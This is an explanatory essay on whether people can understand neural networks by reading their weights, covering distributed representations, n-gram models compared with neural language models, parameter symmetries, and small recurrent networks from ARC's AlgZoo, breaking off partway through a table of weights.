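# Can a Person Understand a Neural Network by Inspecting Its Weights?

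## What it would mean to read a model's weights

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights or parameters, that nobody wrote by hand. The smallest networks that researchers study have about ten weights, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have billions or trillions. Anyone with a copy of a model can print out all its weights. Interpretability is the effort to go beyond watching a model's output and find out what it has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. People often argue that no one could close this gap by inspecting weights, because there are too many for a person to read.

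### Weights, neurons and training

A network consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes on one number. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and its function replaces any negative total with zero. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1.0 − 0.6, so the neuron passes on 0.4. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 0.5 − 0.8, which is negative, so it passes on 0. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. The weights were the same in both runs and the activation changed with the input. (Most neurons also add a constant to the total, which training adjusts like any other weight.)

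Networks usually arrange neurons in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as the inputs to the next. They have many weights because they repeat a small operation many times. If every neuron in a layer of 1,000 connects to every neuron in another layer of 1,000, that single step needs a million weights.

Nobody knows in advance which weights will work. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, developers of language models start with random weights and have the model predict the next word in snippets of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times. The algorithm works to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), engineers "design the rules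 of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

A weight has its value because that value, together with those of the other weights, lowered the loss during training. Nobody chooses beforehand what a weight will measure, as someone does for an entry in a table of word counts, so if the weight corresponds to anything a person could name, somebody has to discover that afterwards. Researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or text about Colorado.

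### One concept per neuron, or a pattern over many

Reading a model's weights would be easy if each feature had its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls that arrangement a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed one, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The layout of the network matches the layout of the knowledge in a local representation, but a distributed representation stores knowledge in the strengths of the connections. Since each connection helps to store many patterns, a reader can't point to a particular place where any one item is stored.

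They wanted this awkward scheme because the overlap between patterns, which makes a distributed code hard to read, also helps the network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, changing the connections for one also changes them for the other, so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections fall on the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the network comes to associate liking onions with whatever distinguishes chimpanzees. A local code needs extra machinery to generalise in this way.

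A small simulation in the same chapter shows how the overlap affects someone trying to read the network. The network had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for elements of meaning, and it learned to link 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of deleting a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word.

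The researchers then added noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially, because retraining had repaired weights that all the words shared. The network could not have worked out the omitted words from the others, since the meanings were random.

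A distributed representation can still be readable. According to Barez and colleagues, Hinton showed in a separate 1986 paper that networks can learn distributed representations by themselves, and that some of the resulting neurons encode features a person can interpret. Researchers now have two further terms for cases that are harder to read. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping patterns that interfere slightly with one another. Hinton and colleagues had already found that broadly tuned, overlapping units encode features accurately only if few of those features are present at the same time.

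### The counting argument

The argument from size has three premises:

1. A model has N weights.
2. A person reads weights slowly, say one per second.
3. To understand the model, a person must read all N.

If N is large enough, no person can understand the model. The arithmetic below is for a reader who never sleeps.

| Weights | Time at one per second |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds |
| 432 | about 7 minutes |
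| 1 million | 11.6 days |
| 67 million | about 2.1 years |
| 1 billion | about 31.7 years |
| 1 trillion | about 31,700 years |

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that because these models have hundreds of billions of connections, a precise explanation of their behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) also treats models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters as too large for a human to inspect unit by unit, and suggests explanations in ordinary language as an alternative.

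The first premise is a fact. The second premise is, if anything, generous, because one second is enough time to read a number but not to think about it. At that rate, a thousand people could divide a trillion weights among themselves and finish in 32 years, but none of them would have read the whole model.

The problem is in the third premise, because people can understand a long list if it has an index. Nobody reads a telephone directory from end to end, but anyone who knows the alphabet can use it and say exactly what each line means. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines by working from file names, function names, comments and summaries, and they open the code itself only where they need to.

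Reading every weight does not guarantee that a person will understand the network. The simulated network from 1986 has 1,200 connections into and out of its middle layer, and the chapter prints all of the network's connection strengths in one diagram. A reader who spent one second on each of those 1,200 would finish in 20 minutes but still could not point to where the network stores a given word.

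So a defender of the argument needs a better premise than length, and there is one. Weights come without labels, and they do not act separately. Another example from the chapter by Hinton and colleagues makes the point with a handful of numbers. Take a toy language in which *wig* and *leg* are words but *weg* and *lig* are not. An output unit should fire for words only, which means that its total input should exceed some threshold *t* for words and stay at or below *t* for the rest. Give it one weight for each letter and call the weights *w*, *l*, *i* and *e*. (All four strings end in *g*, so that letter makes no difference.) The two words require

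*w* + *i* > *t* and *l* + *e* > *t*, which add up to *w* + *l* + *i* + *e* > 2*t*.

The two non-words require

*w* + *e* ≤ *t* and *l* + *i* ≤ *t*, which add up to *w* + *l* + *i* + *e* ≤ 2*t*.

The two cannot both hold, so no choice of weights on single letters will work. The network needs units between the input and the output that respond to combinations of letters, such as *w* followed by *i*. To interpret the weight from such a unit to the output, a person has to know what the unit responds to, which depends on the weights coming into it. The designers knew this here because they had put the unit there. In a trained network with dozens of layers, no one has labeled the units, and the meaning of each weight depends on a long chain of others.

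This version of the argument is much stronger than the one about reading speed, and it applies to small networks as well as large ones. But if someone can find the labels, or groups of weights that act more or less separately, then an index can solve the problem of a large N.

### What "understand" might mean

How well the counting argument works depends on what a person wants from reading the weights. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several different things, and he distinguished some of them. A model is simulatable if a person can start with the input and parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. He used a separate term, algorithmic transparency, for understanding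 the training procedure, such as having a proof that it will settle on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these definitions.

If understanding means simulatability, the counting argument succeeds. In an ordinary dense network, nearly every weight is used in every run, and a language model runs again for each piece of text it produces. Lipton conceded that "reasonable time" is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough that the threshold can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. Models with a better reputation for interpretability can exceed the same limit. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder for a person to run through than a compact neural network.

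Decomposability depends on labels rather than length. But a reader can still misinterpret a labeled weight by considering it alone. Lipton observed that in a linear model that predicts flu risk, the sign of the weight on vaccination can flip depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Philosophers of science encountered a similar problem with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity depends on both the process and the person, and can change as the person learns. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans because they involve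 too many steps for any person or team to follow.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argued that the definition has problems whether the relevant elements are large or small. A scientist can know about every step of a simulation divided into a few large steps, but if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. The counting argument has the same weakness because it assumes that the relevant elements of a network are its individual weights. Beisbart proposed instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. That seems the better standard for networks too, because it allows for degrees and doesn't specify what form the explanation must take.

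Humphreys also quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg which suggests that reading a complete record of a system is not enough to understand it. Someone who tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have a "mountain of computer tape" but would still have to find the things worth knowing, such as temperature and turbulence, which no single entry on the tape records.

### Understanding the recipe instead

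Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubted that a trained network's weights can be summarised the way temperature summarises the motion of many molecules. They noted that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand. The trained network has millions of weights, and in their experience nobody could say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. They concluded that people understand networks best through the rules that produce them, and suggested that neuroscientists should study how brains learn before trying to decode what brains have learned.

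Lillicrap and Kording argue that to understand something is to have a compact description that gives some leverage over it. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. No such short list is known for Go, and whatever rules one writes down, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Recognising objects is more like Go because it depends on many particular facts that no general principle would reveal, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Lillicrap and Kording reported that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that the compressed versions were no more readable. A person can read 100,000 numbers in 28 hours, so length was not the obstacle there either.

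They also rejected comparing brains to a gas or a glass of water, at least when the brains are doing complicated things. Temperature works as a summary because molecules are interchangeable. Brain cells may each be unique, with a history going back to birth, and much the same could be true of neurons in a trained network.

This is the most serious case against reading weights, and it is partly right. A full account of an image network has to include what the network has learned about balloons, and that will never fit on a page. But a long description can still be orderly, and people can look things up in an encyclopaedia even though it doesn't reduce to three rules. The training code also leaves out what people most often want to know, which is what a particular network has learned. The same hundred lines, run on different photographs, produce networks that recognise different things.

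Lillicrap and Kording did allow that someone might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, but they said a programmer should be able to use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the study of learning and the study of trained networks as complementary. A theory of learning could explain how and why mechanisms form, and people who take trained networks apart could find the mechanisms that need explaining.

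### Are matrices the problem?

Some critics of current AI object that training produces "giant inscrutable matrices" (rectangular tables of numbers, in which programs store weights) and think developers should build AI out of something else. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, argues that the alternatives are worse. It says that every generally intelligent system known so far consists of many simple connected units, and that matrices are the easiest of these systems to study. The units in a digital network run in step, and its owner can copy the network and read every value. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection in living tissue or analogue hardware can be a major undertaking.

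The essay then claims that the difficulty comes from what the models learn. Any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent much of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand at first, whatever it was made of. The astronomer Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions must also have looked hopeless, but Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in them.

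The essay is surely right about access, which usually gets too little weight. No neuroscientist has ever had a complete and exact record of a brain. But access is only a start, and Quanta Magazine, which makes the same comparison with a perfect brain map, adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". Brains are also easier to study in one way, because many of their specialised regions sit in roughly the same place from one person to the next, and training does nothing to ensure this across networks.

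The subject matter is only partly to blame for how hard weights are to read. OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, and found that the parts responsible for simple tasks became smaller and easier to follow as the share of zeros rose. The tasks had not changed, so some of the difficulty must come from how developers build and train the network. Kepler's success with Brahe's tables is a fair reason for hope, although he had the advantage of knowing what each column measured.

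### Four questions for any reading

Researchers have claimed to read networks of very different sizes, and these claims are hard to compare without judging each by the same criteria.

A person reading a model's weights may be looking at a single weight, a neuron, a direction that runs across many neurons, or a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that approaches differ on which unit to use, and that the features one popular tool extracts are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. Two careful readers could therefore list different parts for the same model.

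What it means to read a model's weights depends on who or what does the reading, which could be a person with pencil and paper, a specialist with months to work on it, or a second neural network that writes labels. Anyone can read a label in plain English, but it may be false. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that explanations in natural language can quickly stop reflecting the evidence.

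One measure of a reading is how much of the model it covers. An account of one neuron or one behaviour can be correct in every detail and still explain almost nothing about the rest of the model. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, though optimistic, acknowledges that nobody had reverse-engineered the vast majority of weights in models the size of GPT-4.

Another test of a reading is whether it lets someone predict how the network will respond to new inputs, edit it with the expected result, or rebuild the part by hand. Editing is the most common of these tests, but its results need careful interpretation. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers found strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, then changed what the model does with that concept by altering a different place. In other experiments, researchers switched off one component and others took over its function. Whether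 an edit succeeds or fails may therefore not show whether the reader had found the right spot.

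## Predicting the next word: counts compared with learned features

In the early 2000s, the best language models still predicted the next word of a text from tables of counts, in which every entry has a label. Neural language models make the same prediction with learned weights, which have no labels. Comparing the two shows how a model benefits from learned weights and what a reader can no longer see without labels.

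### Tables of counts

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, so a bigram has two words and a trigram has three. An n-gram model estimates the chance of the next word from the *n* − 1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. The estimate is a ratio of two counts:

P(word | context) = count(context, word) / count(context)

*N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), takes its examples from a system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The corpus has 9,332 sentences and 1,446 different words. The word *i* occurs 2,533 times and *want* comes next 827 times, so a model built from these counts gives *want* a probability of 827/2,533, or 0.33, after *i*. The model multiplies such probabilities together to get the probability of a whole sentence, which is 0.000031 for *I want English food*.

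The 0.33 is an explicit statistical estimate, meaning somebody computed it to measure a quantity they had already named. Anyone can check it by recounting in the corpus, without looking at any other entry.

A probability computed from counts can fit the corpus but be wrong for the language as a whole. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if *Chinese* occurs 400 times in a million words, the maximum likelihood estimate of its probability is 0.0004, the value that makes that count most likely, but the word might be very rare in another corpus.

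### Gaps in the table

Most cells in such a table are zero. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct, so there are about 844 million possible bigrams. Even if no pair were repeated, the works could cover only about 0.1% of them. Longer contexts make this much worse, because there are about 7 × 10^17 possible four-word sequences. Only six continuations of *It cannot be* occur in Shakespeare, and a model built on four-word sequences reproduces a line from *King John*.

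A sequence with a count of zero is missing from the corpus but may still be possible. For example, a corpus can contain *ruby* and *slippers* but not *ruby slippers*. If the model uses the zero count directly as its estimate, it gives zero probability to every sentence that contains the phrase.

Smoothing repairs this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to ones that did not. The simplest method adds one to every count. In the restaurant corpus this lowers the probability of *to* after *want* from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much probability moves to pairs that never occurred. Interpolation works better. It takes a weighted average of the trigram, bigram and single-word estimates, with weights that add up to 1 and are chosen to make a separate sample of text as probable as possible. Backoff uses a shorter context only when the longer one has no count. One version, "stupid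 backoff", multiplies the score by a fixed number such as 0.4 each time it shortens the context.

A person can still check a smoothed entry using the counts and the formula. The interpolation weights are fitted rather than counted, but a person can understand them, because each one sets how much the model relies on contexts of a certain length.

These methods fill gaps without taking into account what words have in common. If neither *ocelot slept* nor *table slept* occurs in the corpus, backoff gives both pairs the same score, 0.4 times the overall frequency of *slept*.

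### Words as lists of features

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) wanted a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to assign almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room", since the words in the two sentences play similar roles. Their network gives each word a vector, which is a list of 30 to 100 numbers, and learns the vectors together with the weights that turn them into predictions. The vectors form a distributed representation, in which words used in similar ways should get similar vectors, so training on one sentence also raises the probability of many sentences like it.

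A toy version of this model has two features, animal and furniture. To score *slept* as the next word, it multiplies the previous word's animal feature by 3 and its furniture feature by −2, then adds the results.

| Previous word | Animal | Furniture | Score for *slept* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| ocelot | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 |
| table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5 |

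A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each candidate's score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If the only other candidate is *broke*, with a score fixed at 0, then *slept* has a probability of 92% after *cat*, 90% after *ocelot* and 18% after *table*.

The model can estimate the probability of *slept* after *ocelot* even if the corpus never contained that pair. But *ocelot* must appear in other sentences in the corpus, or training could not have placed its vector near that of *cat*. For a word missing from the vocabulary, Bengio and colleagues suggested starting with an average of the vectors of the words the network predicted in that position, weighted by their probabilities.

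Their full network computes the scores for all possible next words as

*y* = *b* + *Wx* + *U* tanh(*d* + *Hx*).

Here *x* is the vectors of the previous few words joined end to end. *H* and *d* are the weights and constants of a layer of neurons, and tanh squeezes each neuron's total to between −1 and 1. *U* carries the results to the output, *W* is an optional direct connection, and *b* holds one constant for each word. One version had a vocabulary of 17,964 words, looked back five words, and used 100 features and 60 neurons, which gives about 11.9 million parameters by the paper's formula. A table of every possible six-word sequence from that vocabulary would have more than 10^25 cells.

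Bengio and colleagues measured their models by perplexity. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words, so lower is better. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English, the best count-based model scored 312 and the best neural network alone scored 268. Averaging a network's predictions equally with those of a trigram model brought the best score down to 252. They thought this helped because the two kinds of model make errors in different places. On 14 million words of news, the gain over the best count-based model was smaller, at about 8%.

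Sharing features helps only if contexts have something in common. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial n-gram languages. When the next-symbol probabilities were arbitrary, so that one context gave no clue about another, the transformers did worse than count-based methods.

### The same scores from different weights

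In the toy model, somebody chose the features "animal" and "furniture" by hand. Training has no need to keep the two in separate places.

We can plot each word as a point, with the animal feature on the horizontal axis and the furniture feature on the vertical axis. If we rotate all the points and the pair of weights 45 degrees anticlockwise, each pair (*x*, *y*) becomes ((*x* − *y*)/√2, (*x* + *y*)/√2).

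| | Before | After (rounded) | Score for *slept* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.57, 0.71) | 2.5 |
| ocelot | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.49, 0.64) | 2.2 |
| table | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.57, 0.71) | −1.5 |
| weights for *slept* | (3, −2) | (3.54, 0.71) | |

Every stored number has changed, but every score is the same. The scores depend only on the lengths of the arrows from the origin and the angles between them, which rotation preserves. But a person reading the weights would interpret the second feature differently. Its weight used to be −2, which suggests that it counts against *slept*, and is now 0.71, which suggests the opposite. *Cat* and *table* also now have the same second number.

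The same trick works on the network that Bengio and colleagues built, because its word vectors go straight into weighted sums. If someone multiplied all the vectors by a matrix that has an inverse, and built that inverse into *H* and *W*, the network would make the same predictions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, called symmetries, including one in attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier words to use.

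Bengio and colleagues came across a version of this problem. Their training method penalised large weights, and they noted that if the penalty covered *W* and *H* but not the word vectors, *W* and *H* could in theory shrink towards zero while the vectors grew without limit. They did not see this happen in practice. Extending the penalty to the vectors would prevent it, but the two columns of the table above would still have the same penalty, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squares unchanged.

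Rotation usually changes the network's output once each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own total, but other symmetries remain. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but leaves the output the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes a rescaling symmetry for neurons that replace negative totals with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and constant by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, also leaves the output the same. For example, a neuron with incoming weights of 0.5 and −0.2 passes on 0.4 when its inputs are 2 and 3. Doubling those weights to 1.0 and −0.4 makes it pass on 0.8, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.

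Flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron leaves the network's predictions unchanged, although rescaling those weights does not. For the 60 neurons in the network described above, reordering and sign flips alone give about 10^100 different lists of weights that make identical predictions.

Zhao and colleagues report proofs that in many tanh networks, under certain conditions, the only changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same are reordering and sign flips. The weights are therefore not arbitrary, but they have no labels to show what they mean, unlike the rows of a count table, which keep their labels when shuffled.

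A single weight therefore need not estimate any quantity that a person could name, though other things in the network may still be meaningful. For instance, the rotation doesn't change how close *cat* and *ocelot* are. Weights that look like noise can also become readable with a good choice of axes, as happened with a network that learned modular addition.

### Two senses of "averaging"

The word "averages" is misleading when people say, as they sometimes do, that a language model just averages its training data, whether they mean what the network does when it runs or what happened to its weights during training.

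When the network runs, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. In an average, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result lies between the smallest and largest inputs. Interpolated n-gram estimates are averages, but the score of 2.5 for *slept* after *cat* is not, because it is larger than both features (0.9 and 0.1). The weight of −2 also lets one feature count against the word, which an average cannot do.

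Nonlinear functions take the network further from averaging, because its response to a mixture of two cases can be quite different from the average of its responses to each. The neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2 outputs 0.4 for inputs of 2 and 3, and 0 for inputs of 1 and 4, so its average output is 0.2. Averaging the inputs first gives 1.5 and 3.5, for which the neuron outputs 0.05.

During training, the weights accumulate small corrections from many examples. Bengio and colleagues updated their weights after each word of the corpus. The correction to a word's score is proportional to 1 − *p* if that word came next and to −*p* if it did not, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. The correction to a weight is that number times the weight's input and a small constant called the learning rate.

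In the toy model, *p* is 0.92 for *slept* after *cat*. Training raises the animal weight by 0.08 × 0.9 times the learning rate each time *slept* follows *cat*, and lowers it by 0.92 × 0.9 times the learning rate each time *broke* does. These corrections balance if *slept* follows *cat* 92% of the time. So if every context had its own weights, training would end up with the same probabilities as counting.

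This link no longer holds when different contexts share weights. Training on sentences about ocelots and tables also raises and lowers the animal weight, and changes the word vectors at the same time. The weight tends to settle where these changes cancel out, so the resulting probability may not match the observed frequency in any one context. Reordering the corpus doesn't change an average, but it can change the final weights, because each correction depends on *p*, which depends on all the weights at that moment.

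### Weights that start out as counts

There is one stage of training at which weights do measure something with a name. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied transformers early in training, when the weights are close to zero and the model gives all *V* words in its vocabulary about the same probability, 1/*V*. At that point the corrections hardly depend on the weights, so adding them up is much the same as counting. They proved that the output weight linking word *i* to word *j* starts out proportional to

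P(*i*) P(*j* | *i*) − P(*i*)/*V*,

which is the frequency of the bigram minus what it would be if every word were equally likely to follow *i*. The model's other weights start out as combinations of this and two more statistics of the corpus. One measures how similar the words before *i* are to the words before *j*, and the other measures how often *j* appears anywhere earlier in the text than *i*. In a collection of simple children's stories, the bigram statistic links *red* to *ball* and *truck*. The similarity statistic links *happy* to *sad* and *excited*, and the context statistic links *fish* to *pond* and *lake*.

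Im and colleagues then trained a small three-layer model on the stories. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. With a higher rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100.

This is good evidence that weights can estimate named quantities, but the experiment made it unusually easy to see. The small model gave each word its own coordinate instead of a learned vector, so many of the weights corresponded to a pair of known words, like a cell in a bigram table. The model also had not learned very much. Its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35 over the 100 passes, which is equivalent to narrowing the next word from about 3,000 equally likely words, its entire vocabulary, to about 210.

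They also examined Pythia-1.4B, a more ordinary language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They could not read the statistics directly from its weights, so they passed each word through the model and translated the results back into relations between words. Early in training, the weights matched the statistics very closely. Later they diverged, starting in the earlier layers, as the model learned things that simple associations do not capture.

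### What a regression coefficient has

Social scientists and doctors read regression coefficients all the time, but a network's weights are harder to read, even though they are also fitted numbers. Suppose a straight-line formula predicts rent from floor area and distance to the centre. The coefficient on floor area has a defined target, which is the difference in average rent between flats that differ by one square metre and are equally far from the centre. Its standard error estimates how much the coefficient would typically vary from one sample to another. As Lipton's flu example showed, adding a variable can change a coefficient or even flip its sign. But the list of variables is part of the definition, so the reader knows that the target has changed.

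A network's weight usually has neither. To compute something like a standard error for the seventh weight of neuron 12, someone would have to train the network many times and compare that weight across the runs, but neuron 12 might do a different job in each run. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the model's function determines its value. Regression coefficients are identifiable unless some inputs duplicate one another, but the word vectors in the rotation example are not identifiable.

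Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described a similar division between two cultures. One assumes that a particular random process produced the data and estimates its parameters. The other uses algorithms and treats the process as unknown. Horton's article about teaching data science, *Breiman's two cultures*, describes the first as having "interpretation of parameters at the core". Breiman thought that statisticians had worked almost exclusively in the first culture, and that this had led them to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, describes the computer scientists of the 1990s as largely ignoring traditional statistics and often succeeding anyway.

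N-gram tables belong with the first culture, although they are based on the false assumption that an English word depends only on the two or three words before it. Their entries are still easy to read, so a model can have clear parameters without describing the world well.

A neural language model is still a statistical model. Its output estimates the probability of the next word given the context, as a ratio of counts does. Both methods look for the parameters that make the training text most probable, and anyone can test both on new text. The difference lies in the parameters. Each number stored in an unsmoothed count table is itself a prediction, such as the 0.33 probability that *want* follows *i*. A network uses its weights to compute predictions, but the weights themselves do not estimate any named quantity.

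### How far counts reproduce a transformer

If counts and a network estimate the same thing, counts might explain the network's predictions without anyone inspecting its weights. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried this on a transformer with 160 million parameters, trained on the same kind of children's stories. Nguyen used 378 rules, each based on up to seven tokens of context (tokens are words or pieces of words). Each rule kept some tokens, dropped others and treated others as blanks that any token could fill, then predicted the next token from matching passages in the training data.

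The best-fitting rule's top choice matched the transformer's for 79% of predictions, and for 68% with a larger model trained on Wikipedia. But Nguyen picked the best rule separately for each prediction, after seeing what the transformer had predicted. With hundreds of rules to choose from, some agreement is to be expected. A single backoff rule fixed in advance matched only 56.7% of the time on the stories. Nguyen acknowledged this and called the result a description rather than an explanation, because it gives no way to tell beforehand which rule will apply. Nguyen also thought it obvious that the best models of the time went well beyond such rules, for example when asked for a rhyming poem about mathematics.

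Newer work avoids the problem of hindsight by using one formula for all predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 snapshots, taken at different points in training, of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each snapshot, they fitted a regression that used a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words to predict the probability the model gave it. The test sentences did not appear in the models' training data.

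The formula fit best early in training, when the models had learned little more than which words are common. At that point it explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply and levelled off, but after the first few steps of training the formula always explained at least half of the variation. The fit fell most for the largest Pythia models, which by then were also starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard tests. So simple statistics still account for much of what these models predict, but they miss more as the models become more capable, and they probably miss what people most want explained.

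A good fit also doesn't show how the network arrives at its predictions, since very different weights can produce the same probabilities. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found sets of parameters in transformers that are necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions. Part of what a count table does can therefore be traced to particular weights, although none of those weights has to be a count.

### A table with quadrillions of entries

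Count tables can also be far larger than any neural network. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can count n-grams of any length in 5 trillion tokens of text, which contain at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams.

The system doesn't store those counts. It stores a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Take the tiny corpus *the cat slept the cat ran*, with its words numbered from 1 to 6. Sorting puts the positions in this order:

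- 5: *cat ran*
- 2: *cat slept the cat ran*
- 6: *ran*
- 3: *slept the cat ran*
- 4: *the cat ran*
- 1: *the cat slept the cat ran*

All copies of a phrase end up next to each other in the list. *The cat* takes up the last two entries, so its count is 2. One of these continues with *slept*, so the estimated probability of *slept* after *the cat* is 1/2. To count a phrase in a huge corpus, the program only has to find the first and last entries that start with it.

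To predict a token, the system finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and checks what came next. In a test using 360 billion tokens, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same text. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, it did so more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing names and common phrases but poor at recalling facts. Combining its estimates with those of neural models lowered the neural models' perplexity by up to 73%.

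People can use the same kind of index to examine a neural model's output. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest passages in the output that appear word for word in the training data. A match shows where the words occurred before, but the model might have written them even if it had not been trained on that passage.

At one entry per second, reading 2 quadrillion counts would take about 63 million years, 2,000 times as long as reading a trillion weights. A person could never read the whole table but can look up any entry in it. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the system takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase and find every place it occurs. There is no similar search for finding out what one of a trillion weights means.

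## Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

Even very small networks can be hard to understand, so length is not the only obstacle. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, most of which nobody has fully explained. Each was trained on a simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on one task, finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its researchers think they fully understand a network with 10 weights and more or less understand one with 32. They also put substantial effort into one with 432, which a person could read in about seven minutes, but did not manage to understand it.

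### How the networks compute

These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. All the neurons start at zero. When a number *x* arrives, their activations *h* change to

ReLU(*Wh* + *Ux*),

where ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. After the last number, the network computes one output for each position in the list, as *Vh*. Its answer is the position with the largest output.

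With *d* neurons and a list of *n* numbers, *U* has *d* weights, one from the input to each neuron. *W* has *d*² weights, because every neuron feeds into every neuron, including itself. *V* has *nd* weights, one from each neuron to each output.

| Neurons | List length | *U* | *W* | *V* | Total weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 32 | 98.5% |
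| 16 | 10 | 16 | 256 | 160 | 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracies are for lists of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.

### The network with 10 weights

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. After studying the trained network, ARC built a cleaner version by hand, with these weights:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *U*: from the input | 1 | −1 |
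| *W*: from the first neuron | −1 | 1 |
| *W*: from the second neuron | 1 | −1 |
| *V*: to the first output | 1 | −1 |
| *V*: to the second output | −1 | 1 |

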